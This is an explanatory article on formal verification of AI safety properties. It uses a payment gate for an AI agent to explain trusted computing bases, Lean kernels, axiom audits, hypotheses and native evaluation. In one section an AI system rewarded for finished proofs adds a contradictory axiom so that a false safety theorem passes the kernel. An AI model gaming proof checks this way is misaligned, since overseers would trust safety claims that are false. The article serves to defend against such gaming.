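# Formal verification of AI safety properties and the trusted computing base of proof assistants

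## What must be trusted when a computer checks a proof?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program or chip, behaves as a written specification requires. A proof covers every input, not just the ones tested, provided that someone has described both the system and the requirement in a language precise enough for a machine to follow. The requirement is often a safety property, a statement that the system never does a specified bad thing on any input or run of the model (the formal description of the system). People, and increasingly AI systems, write such proofs in proof assistants, which are programs that hold formal definitions and proofs and check them mechanically. The most relevant here are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle.

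A machine-checked proof rules out many errors, but some remain possible. These lie in what computer security calls the trusted computing base, the set of hardware, firmware and software in which a fault could break a system's security guarantee. Faults outside the base cannot break the guarantee. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on a component, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. For example, operating systems with long records of security bugs are in the trusted bases of most of the world's computers.

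The trusted computing base (trusted base for short) of a verified system is everything that must be correct for the verification claim to hold and that the verification itself does not check. What it includes depends on the claim. For example, a web server is outside the trusted base of the operating system it runs on, because an intruder who takes over the server does not necessarily gain any power over the rest of the machine. But an online shop that relies on the server to keep customer accounts separate has to include it in its trusted base. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the trusted base of a computer, or of Lean, without specifying the claim.

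### A gate for payments

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy things and puts a gate between the agent and the bank account. The gate stores one number, *s*, which is the amount already spent and starts at 0. When the agent requests a payment of *a* dollars, where *a* is a non-negative whole number, the gate approves it only if *s* + *a* is at most 200, and then replaces *s* with *s* + *a*. Otherwise it refuses the payment and leaves *s* unchanged. The safety property is that approved payments never total more than $200.

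The proof is a short induction showing that s always equals the total of the payments approved so far, and that this total is at most 200. Both claims hold at the start, when s is 0 and the gate has approved nothing. Now suppose both hold when a request for amount a arrives. If s + a is at most 200, the gate approves the request, and s and the total both become s + a, so both claims still hold. If s + a is more than 200, the gate refuses the request and neither number changes. Both claims therefore hold after any finite number of requests.

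The theorem covers every possible list of requests, so it holds however capable the agent is and whether it is honest, confused or trying to overspend. This is much of the appeal of proving something about a gate around an AI system instead of about the system itself. But a gate that refuses every request also satisfies the theorem, because a safety property only rules out bad events. The theorem is also about a number s in a model, and no proof about the model can show that the real gate's s matches what the bank has paid out, which is a question about the specification.

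### From source text to kernel

In Lean, the heart of the gate takes a few lines:

```lean
def step (s a : Nat) : Nat :=
  if s + a ≤ 200 then s + a else s

theorem step_le (s a : Nat) (h : s ≤ 200) : step s a ≤ 200 := by
  unfold step
  split <;> assumption
```

The function `step` gives the amount spent after one request. The theorem `step_le` states that if `s` is at most 200 before the request, the amount is still at most 200 after it; `h` names the assumption. The proof comes after `by` and consists of tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `unfold` replaces `step` with its definition, `split` creates separate cases for approval and refusal, and `assumption` proves each case using a fact already available. A second theorem, proved by induction on the list of requests, extends the result to any number of requests.

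*Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, describes how Lean processes this text. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands any shorthand notation and translates the tree into Lean's core language, a compact type theory in which everything is explicit. To do this, it must also supply what the author left out, which is often a lot. An introduction by the Lean community gives the example of an expression containing "+", where the types of the variables are missing and "+" may have several meanings. In `step`, the elaborator has to work out that "+" means addition of natural numbers and that a program can decide the comparison with 200. Elaboration also includes running the tactics.

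The tactics produce a proof term, the complete low-level proof object. In Lean's type theory, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so the proof term for `step_le` is a function. Given numbers s and a and a proof that s ≤ 200, it returns a proof that `step s a` ≤ 200. This term goes to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the steps. The kernel checks that the theorem's name is new and that the statement is a well-formed type with no unbound variables. It then computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If the two match, up to the computation steps that the logic permits, the kernel accepts the theorem; otherwise, Lean reports an error.

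The kernel does not search for proofs or fill in missing pieces. It also has no syntactic check that recursive functions terminate, because the elaborator must first rewrite each one into a form whose rules guarantee termination. According to Lean's account, the kernel receives this rewritten version, while the compiler receives the definition with its recursion intact. If a function runs the gate over a list of requests, theorems about it therefore apply to the kernel's version, but the computer executes the compiler's version, and the kernel does not check that the two agree.

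Now suppose that `split` had a bug and omitted the case of refusal. The term it built would not have the type that the statement requires, so the kernel would reject it. The user would lose time but would not end up with a false theorem. This is why Lean's manual can say that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness. Rocq's manual describes the same division of labour, in which tactics build a proof term piece by piece and a kernel verifies it. Aesop, a widely used automation tool for Lean, even uses a data type that breaks the rules of Lean's logic. Its developers marked the type `unsafe`, which keeps it out of all proofs. As ammkrn explains, users can still export and verify what Aesop produces without verifying Aesop itself.

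The kernel checks only the proof term, so it treats a term the same way whether it came from a careful logician, a buggy tactic, an author who wants to cheat, or a language model on its thousandth attempt. This protection covers only the proof. An author who also chooses the statement can prove something irrelevant, and one who may add axioms (statements the system accepts without proof) can assume the conclusion. The kernel must also run undisturbed, and tactics can do anything a program can do. Lean (2026), in the notes to release 4.32.1, acknowledged that malicious code in the same process as the kernel has blunt ways of getting bad proofs accepted. Lean's guide to validating a proof distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. Safety claims with AI-written proofs therefore normally require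 the stricter precautions meant for malicious proofs.

### Proof objects and protected theorems

Specialists say that a system like Lean satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program be able to check the finished proof. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who began the early proof checker Automath in 1967. The main alternative is the LCF architecture. Paulson (2022) compares the two in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, though he is not a neutral party, since he helped create Isabelle, which follows the LCF design.

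In 1972, Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than one megabyte of memory, which stored proofs filled up. To save memory, Milner designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to carry out the steps of a proof and then discard them, keeping only the theorem. Because a theorem was then just a value in a program, he needed a way to stop people from making one up, so he gave theorems a protected type. Only a fixed set of functions can create a value of that type, and each function is an axiom or an inference rule of the logic. For instance, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". No function takes a bare formula and returns it as a theorem. The programming language's type checker enforces this restriction, so a faulty tactic may fail to prove anything, but any theorem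 it does produce follows by the rules.

If a system stores a proof object, a sceptic can write a checker from scratch and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. An LCF system produces no such object, so the sceptic must trust the kernel that ran at the time and, though Paulson does not say this, the programming language that protected the theorem type. Paulson accepts that the kernel must be trusted, but he objects to what he sees as an air of moral superiority among defenders of the de Bruijn criterion, and he remarks that Coq users have many tricks of their own for keeping proof objects small. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text that chose the proof-object design for its own teaching system, agrees that neither architecture is automatically sound. An error in an LCF system's inference functions or in a proof checker's rules makes the system unsound.

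Proof objects reduce what must be trusted only if someone rechecks them independently. If nobody exports a Lean proof and rechecks it elsewhere, the user is relying on the parser, the elaborator and the rest of Lean as well as the kernel, as ammkrn notes. Several independent checkers are available for Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs checkers on a common set of tests, lists programs in Rust, Haskell, C# and x86-64 assembly alongside the official C++ kernel. According to slides by Lean (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, argues similarly that soundness bugs are rare and mostly occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, and so wrote no tests. A second programmer will probably overlook different things.

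Paulson prefers proofs that people can read, which neither design addresses. A protected type means nothing to a sceptical mathematician, and an independent checker is still a large body of code. A readable proof can also reveal a wrong definition, because its steps differ from what the reader expects. For example, if someone had forgotten to add a to s in the gate's `step` function, it would always return s. The theorem `step_le` would still be true, and both the kernel and an independent checker would accept its proof. But the proof would never use the test s + a ≤ 200, and a reader who noticed that would want to know why.

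### Counting the trusted code

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to find out how small the trusted part can be. They built the smallest useful checker they could for one real application, proof-carrying code, in which a supplier whom the recipient does not trust sends a machine-language program with a proof that the program is safe to run. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

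They first had to say what "safe" means. A state of the machine is a pair (r, m) of register contents and memory contents, and the arrow ↦ stands for the execution of one instruction. Their definition reads:

safe-state(r, m) ≡ ∀r′, m′. (r, m) ↦* (r′, m′) ⇒ ∃r″, m″. (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″)

A state (r, m) is safe if every state the machine can reach from it, in any number of steps, has a next state. Appel and colleagues defined the arrow so that illegal instructions and memory accesses outside the permitted range have no next state. A program that never gets stuck therefore never executes an illegal instruction or accesses memory outside that range. A program is safe if it starts in a safe state wherever in memory it is loaded. The theorem about the gate has a similar form, with "s is at most 200" as the condition on every reachable state.

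The trusted base, excluding the machinery underneath it, came to 2,668 lines. Appel and colleagues cite measurements of 50,000 to 200,000 lines for the trusted bases of various Java virtual machines, the programs that run downloaded Java code. They also cite a rate of about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first browsers that supported Java. At that rate, a Java virtual machine would have about 17 to 67 such bugs and the new checker about one. These estimates are not forecasts, since code written for scrutiny differs from browser code, but they explain why people who build checkers count lines.

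The checker, written in C, takes up only 803 of the lines, and more than half of those are a parser. The core that handles and type-checks proofs takes 278. The other 1,865 lines, 70 per cent of the total, state the logic and the safety theorem, and most of them describe the Sparc processor's instructions and what each one does. All of these lines must be trusted, because an error in any definition that the theorem's statement uses, directly or indirectly, can make it the wrong theorem. Definitions that appear only inside the proof need not be trusted, since the checker examines them. "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," they write, and they note that a second checker would help with only about a third of their trusted base. They had no independent version of the rest.

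To keep the line count low, the developers rewrote the specification by hand in explicit form. It had originally left many details for a larger tool to fill in. Including the part of the tool that did this would have added about 5,000 lines to the trusted base, and trusting its output instead would have meant reading 11,000 lines of specification. They also avoided library functions and used two operating-system calls, one to read the input and one to quit. They did add 55 lines of C so that the checker could do 32-bit arithmetic itself, because stating the arithmetic facts as axioms would have taken millions of lines. Native evaluation, in which a proof assistant compiles and runs a program and accepts the result as an axiom, also expands the trusted code to allow more computation, but on a much larger scale.

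Appel and colleagues concluded that a machine-checked proof of the checker's own correctness would enlarge the trusted base, because another checker, with its own axioms and specifications, would have to verify that proof. They did think that comparing the specification with a real processor would give people better grounds for trust. A chain of checkers verifying other checkers has to end in something that people inspect or test.

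Lean's kernel is much larger. Answering a question on the Lean community's chat server, van Doorn (2025) put it at about 20,000 lines, with a question mark and a warning that some of his answer might be wrong. He added that he did not believe anyone had tried to make it as small as possible. If his estimate is right, the kernel is some 25 times the size of the C program that Appel and colleagues wrote. The comparison is loose, because Lean's logic has many more built-in features and because the 20,000 lines don't include a description of the system being verified. That description is two lines long for the gate, but it would be much longer for a real payment service, and for an AI system it may be the largest part of the trusted base.

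### The layers of trust

Counts of a proof checker's source code leave out the software and hardware that run it. Miller (2019), in *Formal proof and trust*, argues that only machines produce formal proofs and only machines can check them, so anyone who relies on one also relies on parsers, printers, compilers, run-time systems and hardware, all of which are known to have had faults. Appel and colleagues' checker offers a way to avoid trusting the compiler, because it compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough that a determined person could read them and compare them with the C program. Hardly any other software is small enough to check this way.

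How much of this machinery must be trusted depends on whether the claim is a theorem about a program or a statement about how the running program behaves. Carneiro (2023), whose master's thesis describes Lean's type theory, listed what a user of a compiled Lean program has to trust. Any theorem depends on the logic being sound, the proof having actually been checked, and the hardware and operating system having worked correctly. Compiling and running the program adds further assumptions. Lean's compiler must preserve the program's meaning when translating it to C, and the C compiler must do the same when translating it to machine code. Wherever a library replaces a Lean definition with faster hand-written code, that code must match the definition. The theorem about the gate doesn't depend on these further assumptions, but a company that runs the compiled gate must trust them all.

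The trusted base can also shrink. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose C code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool also verifies the output of the compiler and linker on the processor architectures it supports, so neither has to be trusted there. Some low-level parts must still be trusted, including hand-written assembly, cache handling and the code that starts the machine, and the developers rely on thorough manual review for these.

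No such tool exists for the last step, from the formal description to the world. Paulson considers the match between a formal definition and real-world constraints inherently imprecise, and he complains in particular about security proofs whose models favour the desired result. The table lists the layers for the gate, each with one way it could fail while the proof still looks good.

| Layer | What has to be right | A failure in the payment gate |
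|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | The formal text means what its readers take it to mean | `step` never adds a to s, so the theorem describes a gate that does not count |
| Axioms | The assumptions accepted without proof do not contradict each other and are true of the model | An added axiom contradicts arithmetic, and every limit becomes provable |
| Kernel | The checker enforces the rules of the logic | A bug lets through a proof that skips the case of refusal |
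| Compiler and runtime | The machine code does what the checked definition describes | The compiled addition turns a very large sum into a small one |
| Hardware | Processor and memory carry out the instructions faithfully | A flipped bit lowers the stored value of s |
| Link to the deployed system | The real system behaves like the model, and nothing gets around it | The agent also holds a card whose payments never reach the gate |

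## How do axioms enlarge the trusted base?

An axiom in Lean is a name with a type and no definition. Because statements are types and proofs are expressions of those types, anyone who imports an axiom whose type is a statement can use it as a proof of that statement. The kernel checks that the statement is well formed, but not that it is true, so each axiom adds a statement that people must trust. Lean's manual warns that a proof using an axiom deserves trust only if the axiom is true and consistent with the other axioms in use, and that Lean cannot check this.

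### Lean's three standard axioms

Lean comes with three mathematical axioms, and most developments in Lean use at least one of them:

```lean
axiom propext {p q : Prop} : (p ↔ q) → p = q

axiom Quot.sound {T : Sort u} {r : T → T → Prop} {x y : T} :
  r x y → Quot.mk r x = Quot.mk r y

axiom Classical.choice {T : Sort u} : Nonempty T → T
```

The axiom `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two statements equal whenever each implies the other. For the payment gate, "s + a ≤ 200 is false" and "200 < s + a" are different expressions, but each implies the other, so with `propext` a proof can replace one with the other anywhere inside a larger statement.

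`Quot.sound` concerns quotients, which treat different objects as the same. Arithmetic modulo 7, for example, can be built from the natural numbers and a relation r that holds between numbers with the same remainder. Lean's logic already has operations that form the type `Quot r` and send each number to its class, but they do not make the classes of 4 and 11 equal. Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* points out that these operations would work just as well if `Quot r` were the original type. `Quot.sound` adds the missing equality. It also implies function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

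`Classical.choice` turns a proof that a type has at least one element into an element of that type, without giving a way to compute it. Lean therefore requires a definition that uses choice to produce data to be marked `noncomputable` and does not compile it, so a gate defined this way could not run. A proof about a gate can still use choice, because the compiler discards proofs.

Together the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every statement p is either true or false. This result is called Diaconescu's theorem. Let U be the set of Boolean values x for which "x = true or p" holds, and let V be the set for which "x = false or p" holds. U contains true and V contains false, so neither is empty, and choice gives an element u of U and an element v of V. By the definitions of U and V, either p holds, or u is true and v is false. In the second case p must be false. If p held,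 both sets would contain both values, so `propext` and function extensionality would make them the same set, and choice would give the same element for each, contradicting the fact that u and v differ.

The main reason to think that the three axioms are consistent is that they can be interpreted in set theory. In this interpretation, each type is a set, every true statement is the same one-element set, and every false statement is the empty set. `propext` then holds because equivalent statements are the same set. `Quot.sound` holds because `Quot r` is a set of equivalence classes, and `Classical.choice` holds because set theory has an axiom of choice. Carneiro constructed such an interpretation for the whole of Lean's type theory, so a proof of `False` in that theory would give a contradiction in set theory.

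*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) states that Lean's type theory is equiconsistent with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. "Equiconsistent" means that if either theory is free of contradictions, so is the other. The result combines Carneiro's work with earlier work by Benjamin Werner. Lean's manual calls the three axioms "known to be consistent", but this depends on the set theory being consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents any consistent theory of this strength from proving its own consistency. Few mathematicians worry about this assumption, and it is very secure compared with the others behind a safety claim. However, the result applies to the logic on paper, and a kernel that implements the logic incorrectly could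 still accept a proof of `False`.

### How an axiom audit works

The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms on which a named theorem depends. To find them, Lean collects every name in the theorem's statement and proof term, then the names in the definitions and proofs behind those, and so on until it finds no new ones. The results often surprise authors. In one of the manual's examples, a function returns the next odd number along with a proof that the number is odd. The source mentions no axiom, yet the list contains all three standard ones because the tactics used them. An audit therefore looks for axioms other than these three.

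A theorem's axiom list may contain `sorryAx`. Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean fills the gap with the axiom `sorryAx`, which supplies an element of any type and hence a proof of any statement. Lean also uses `sorryAx` when a tactic fails and leaves a proof incomplete. Suppose someone leaves the proof of `step_le` unfinished and uses it to prove the theorem about lists of requests. Lean displays a warning at `step_le`, but according to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the editor still puts blue check marks next to the theorem about lists, whose own proof has no gap. For that theorem, only the axiom list reveals the problem, because it includes `sorryAx`. The list also includes any axioms that Lean creates for native evaluation.

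Rocq's counterpart, `Print Assumptions`, follows dependencies in the same way but prints each axiom's statement as well as its name. Rocq has no general-purpose `sorryAx`. When an author ends a proof with `Admitted`, the unproved lemma itself becomes an axiom. Rocq's list therefore shows which lemma lacks a proof, while Lean's shows only that some proof is missing. Excluded middle and choice are not part of Rocq's core logic either, so they appear on the list when a theorem uses them.

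Isabelle normally keeps no proof term to search. It allows oracles, which are functions that create theorems without using the rules of inference, for example when an external solver reports success. The kernel tags each such theorem with the oracle's name and passes the tag on to every theorem derived from it. The command `thm_oracles` prints these tags, including the tag for `sorry`, which is itself an oracle. Axioms that an author adds are not oracles and do not appear, so a reviewer has to look for them separately.

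### An axiom that breaks the gate

Suppose a programmer writes the gate's test wrongly, so that it compares each single payment with the limit instead of comparing the running total. The proof of `step_le` no longer works for this gate. An engineer in a hurry, or an AI system that gets a reward for every finished proof, adds the missing fact as an axiom:

```lean
def badStep (s a : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ 200 then s + a else s

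axiom badStep_le (s a : Nat) (h : s ≤ 200) : badStep s a ≤ 200

theorem contradiction : False :=
  absurd (badStep_le 150 150 (by decide)) (by decide)
```

The last theorem applies the axiom with s = 150 and a = 150. The amount already spent is below 200, as the axiom requires. The faulty gate approves the payment because 150 ≤ 200, so `badStep 150 150` is 300, and the axiom yields 300 ≤ 200. Arithmetic proves that 300 ≤ 200 is false, and this contradiction proves `False`. Every statement follows from `False`, including that the gate never lets more than $5 through and that it lets $1 million through.

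An author who relies on `badStep_le` may never notice the contradiction. The induction over lists of requests works just as it did with `step_le`, and it produces a plausible-looking theorem that no sequence of requests brings the total above 200. The theorem is false for two requests of 150, yet the kernel accepts its proof. An axiom audit would list `badStep_le`, and running the function on 150 and 150 would return 300.

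Contradictions can be much harder to spot. Lean's manual gives the example of a well-known principle about generic functions, which work on lists of any type. In many programming languages, such a function cannot behave differently depending on the type, so applying an operation g to every item before calling the function gives the same result as applying g afterwards. Adding this principle to Lean as an axiom creates a contradiction, because excluded middle makes it possible to define a generic function that returns the empty list if the type is the natural numbers and otherwise returns its input unchanged. Take a list containing only the single element of a one-element type, and let g turn that element into the number 42. If g is applied first, the function receives a list of numbers and returns the empty list. If g is applied last, the result is [42]. The new axiom says these two results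 are equal, which is false. The principle fails in Lean only because of the standard axioms.

*ProofGate* audited 635 published Lean proofs of competition problems, written by the language models DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. It found no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard ones and those for trusting the compiler. This is encouraging, but the models were given the statements to prove, and those statements were about numbers rather than deployed software. An AI system that formalises a real payment service must also choose the definitions and assumptions.

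### Consistent but untrue

An axiom can also be wrong without contradicting anything. Suppose the gate is correct and the company wants a theorem about its bank account. The author declares a function `paidOut` from lists of requests to dollars without defining it, and adds the axiom that `paidOut` always equals the gate's own total. This axiom cannot introduce a contradiction. If a proof of `False` used it, we could replace `paidOut` throughout the proof with the function that computes the gate's total. The axiom would then state that the gate's total equals itself, which needs no assumption. The result would be a proof of `False` without the axiom, so Lean would have been inconsistent already.

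The axiom may still be untrue. If the bank charges $3 per payment, two approved payments of $100 cost the company $206. The theorem that the account never pays out more than $200 follows from the axiom, but it is false for this account. It would be true for an account from which the bank takes no fees and makes no other payments, and bank statements could show whether an account meets those conditions. By contrast, a theorem that depends on `badStep_le` is not evidence about any gate.

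*Reflections on Trusting Lean* notes that Lean can construct a model of ZFC together with the statement that ZFC is contradictory. This theory is therefore consistent if Lean is, even though nearly all mathematicians believe the added axiom is false.

### Assumptions that never reach the list

The author of the faulty gate could have avoided the axiom by making the same assumption a hypothesis of the theorem:

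```lean
theorem badRun_le
    (H : ∀ s a, s ≤ 200 → badStep s a ≤ 200)
    (requests : List Nat) :
    requests.foldl badStep 0 ≤ 200 := by
  have key : ∀ (l : List Nat) (s : Nat), s ≤ 200 →
      l.foldl badStep s ≤ 200 := by
    intro l
    induction l with
    | nil => intro s h; exact h
    | cons a l ih => intro s h; exact ih _ (H s a h)
  exact key requests 0 (by decide)
```

Here `foldl` runs the gate over the whole list, starting from 0. `#print axioms badRun_le` does not list `H`, because `H` is an input to the theorem and not a declared constant. The theorem is true, but it establishes only that the faulty gate would respect the limit overall if it respected the limit at every step. The faulty gate does not meet that condition, so the theorem is useless.

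Proving T from an axiom A is logically no stronger than proving "if A, then T" without the axiom. But a contradictory axiom makes every result that depends on it unreliable, while a contradictory hypothesis affects only its own theorem, because anyone who wants to use the theorem must first prove the hypothesis, which is impossible. Hypotheses are therefore safer than axioms, but an automatic axiom audit cannot find them. Replacing an axiom with a hypothesis shortens the audit's list without strengthening the safety claim.

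A hypothesis can also be much less conspicuous than `H`. An author might define a structure called `Gate` that bundles a step function with a proof that the function respects the limit. A theorem about "any gate g" then assumes the limit, but a reader has to look up the definition of `Gate` to see this. An assumption in a type class is even less visible. A type class is a structure whose value Lean looks for automatically, so the assumption appears only as a name in square brackets in the theorem's statement. In both cases, someone who applies the theorem to a particular gate has to supply the proof at some point. If no one ever applies it to a particular gate, the assumption may go unexamined.

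Slides from a 2026 course at VIASM, a mathematics institute in Hanoi, present a Lean project in ordinary mathematics with 100 public theorems, no `sorry`, and only the three standard axioms. Some of its corollaries still depend on an assumption named `EDLTranscendenceBarrier`, and the slides warn that "sorry-free" does not mean "assumption-free".

### Certificates for language-model pipelines

Recent work on AI systems includes assumptions of both kinds. The Lean certificates in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) cover the ordinary computations around a language model, such as checking an answer against retrieved documents or deciding whether to permit an action, but not the model itself. A certificate counts as valid if the kernel accepts it and its axiom list contains only the standard axioms and a declared set of further ones. Of 46 audited declarations,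 17 depend on no axioms, and none depends on `sorryAx`.

One certificate gives a confidence interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent measurements lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With 20 runs of a model and t = 0.3, this bound is about 5.5 per cent. The audit lists the axioms `HoeffdingInequality` and `IIDSamples` in addition to the standard ones.

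The axiom `HoeffdingInequality` stands for a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, so a formal proof can replace it. Similar results already have machine-checked proofs. *From Agents to Axioms* describes a machine-edited Lean library of statistical learning theory that covers the related Azuma inequality and accepts only proofs that pass an axiom audit.

`IIDSamples` is the assumption that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, which no mathematical proof can establish for a deployed system. Suppose that a model answers correctly for half of all random seeds, and that a software error gives all 20 runs the same seed. The answers are then all correct or all wrong, so the measured success rate is either 100 per cent or zero. Both are 50 points from the true rate, although the chance of missing by even 30 points is about 5.5 per cent according to the certificate.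 Koomullil accepts that this assumption is permanent and proposes recording the seeds and the model's state before each run, so that an auditor can check for such errors.

An axiom on the list can also assert less than its name suggests. The certificate for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) depends on an axiom called `ParaphraseOracle`. Its type shows that it only introduces a relation between a text and two lists of rewordings, without stating that the relation ever holds. The assumption that it holds is in a field of the certificate structure, `h_paraphrase_valid`. Lean cannot prove that an unspecified relation holds, so filling this field for an actual text requires another axiom. The worked example adds `example_paraphrase_oracle` for this purpose.

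The axiom `innerProd_sub` has a more serious problem. Koomullil classes it with `HoeffdingInequality` as standard mathematics that still needs a formal proof. It states that ⟨u − v, w⟩ = ⟨u, w⟩ − ⟨v, w⟩, where ⟨u, w⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. This is elementary if u and v have the same length, but the printed axiom does not require this, and it computes u − v with `List.zipWith`, a Lean function that stops at the end of the shorter list. If u = [1], v = [] and w = [1], then u − v is the empty list, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 1 − 0 = 1. The axiom therefore implies that 0 = 1. Redefining the inner product would not help, because setting v = [] in the axiom forces every inner product to be zero.

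As printed, `innerProd_sub` has the same defect as `badStep_le`. The audit lists it under `robust_similarity_sq`, the main theorem about embeddings, so the proof of that theorem establishes nothing until someone repairs the axiom. A simple repair is to require that the embeddings have the same length, as an encoder's outputs do, which makes the statement true and provable. The audit worked as intended, but it listed the contradictory axiom under a name that looks harmless. If `innerProd_sub` had been a hypothesis of the theorem, the first person to apply the theorem would have had to prove it and would have discovered the error.

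### Trust in an oracle as a type class

Two papers from a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, handle their main assumption differently. Both concern the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the others may not. For example, two AI agents each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose each agent declares its choice to a program that makes both cooperate if both declare "cooperate" and makes both defect otherwise. If the other agent declares "cooperate", an agent gets 4 by doing the same and 2 by declaring "defect". If the other declares "defect", it gets 2 whatever it declares, so declaring "cooperate" never leaves it worse off.

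*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* proves a general version of this result for two or more players. Its source code lists the axioms that each of its 56 declarations is expected to depend on, and a Lean command makes the build fail if any list changes. None of the 56 uses axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

The result also requires that the declarations can be trusted, meaning that an external attestation faithfully reflects what the agent intends. This assumption is in a type class called `TrustedOracle`, so it appears on none of the 56 lists, but the paper presents the class as the development's single trust assumption and provides two examples. An oracle that satisfies the condition shows that the assumption can be met, unlike `H` for the faulty gate. An oracle that fails the condition shows that the assumption excludes something. Koomullil's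 unspecified `ParaphraseOracle` relation offers neither assurance.

Neither example shows that any real attestation service is truthful. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, which uses the same type class, works out an oracle based on a deterministic chain, but for real deployments it only sketches designs that use secure hardware or digital credentials. Anyone relying on the theorem has to establish by other means that the actual service is truthful, just as a user of the Hoeffding certificate has to check that the runs were independent.

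A rule against custom axioms would reject the Hoeffding certificate and accept both commitment papers, even though all three depend on an unproved claim about the outside world. The rule would still be sensible because it encourages authors to state such claims as hypotheses, which cannot make Lean inconsistent. But a reviewer who follows it must also read the hypotheses.

### What "no sorry, no custom axioms" means

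If a theorem's axiom list is accurate and contains only standard axioms, and the kernel works correctly, then the theorem follows from its definitions and hypotheses without relying on an unfinished lemma or an added axiom such as `badStep_le`. This is valuable for AI-written proofs that no one has read line by line. But the hypotheses may be false or impossible to satisfy, and the definitions may describe the wrong thing.

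*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's source code. It names ten definitions as the trusted base that readers have to check, including those for the length of a proof and for what a program plays, and restates all ten in one file. One of them defines a theory of arithmetic with an extra "action axiom". That axiom belongs to the theory under study and not to Lean, so `#print axioms` does not list it.

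Koomullil tested a system whose certificates check an AI agent's actions before they take effect and depend on no axioms, not even the standard ones. It blocked 67 per cent of 18 unsafe actions, compared with 28 per cent for a simple list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95 per cent. The remaining third got through because of gaps in the hand-written conditions for a permissible action, not because of faults in the proofs.

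## What does native evaluation add to the trusted base?

An axiom audit can reveal axioms that no author wrote. Lean creates some of them itself when a proof relies on native evaluation, meaning the output of a compiled program. Authors use native evaluation when a proof needs more calculation than the kernel can do in a reasonable time.

### Proof by computation

The proof of `step_le` covers all amounts with one short argument. When no such argument exists, a proof has to check every case, which could mean each of 10,000 values in a precomputed table. In a proof by computation, the author writes a yes-or-no procedure to do the checking, proves once that the property holds whenever the procedure returns yes, and then runs it.

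The payment gate doesn't need this method but illustrates it. If the amount spent and the request each range from 0 to 200, there are 201 × 201 = 40,401 pairs. The function `check n` goes through all pairs (s, a) of numbers below n and returns `true` if `step s a` ≤ 200 for every pair. Induction on n proves that `check n = true` implies this bound for all those pairs. The author still has to prove `check 201 = true` to get the theorem for the 40,401 pairs.

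The last step uses a rule, present in both Rocq and Lean, that two expressions are interchangeable if they compute to the same normal form, the result that remains when no further computation step applies. Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, calls this the most interesting rule in Rocq's type theory. It makes a proof of 2 = 2 also a proof of 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, if `check 201` computes to `true`, the trivial proof of `true = true` is also a proof of `check 201 = true`. This proof term is a few symbols long and contains none of the 40,401 cases. The work of checking it is in computing `check 201`, so it matters which evaluator does the computation.

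Lean authors rarely write `check` by hand. Lean's library has decision procedures for common kinds of statement, each of which returns either a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation, and Lean combines them automatically. For the gate, it combines a procedure for "≤" with one that tries every number below a bound:

```lean
theorem step_grid : ∀ s < 201, ∀ a < 201, step s a ≤ 200 := by
  decide +kernel
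```

### Three versions of `decide`

With plain `decide`, the elaborator finds the decision procedure and evaluates it. If the answer is no, Lean reports that the statement is false. If the answer is yes, the elaborator builds a short proof term and passes it to the kernel. The kernel evaluates the procedure again to check the term, and only this second evaluation matters for trust.

`decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's evaluation and uses only kernel evaluation. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel can also unfold every definition, whereas settings prevent the elaborator from unfolding some of them. Kernel evaluation adds no axiom, and an external checker can repeat the whole calculation, so neither `decide` nor `decide +kernel` enlarges the trusted base. However, the kernel has built-in shortcuts for arithmetic on natural numbers, and ammkrn notes that external checkers with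 the same shortcuts probably rely on a library for big numbers. Such a library can therefore be part of the trusted base even without native evaluation.

`decide +native`, also available as `native_decide`, compiles the procedure and runs it as an ordinary program. The kernel receives only the answer and does not carry out any of the 40,401 comparisons.

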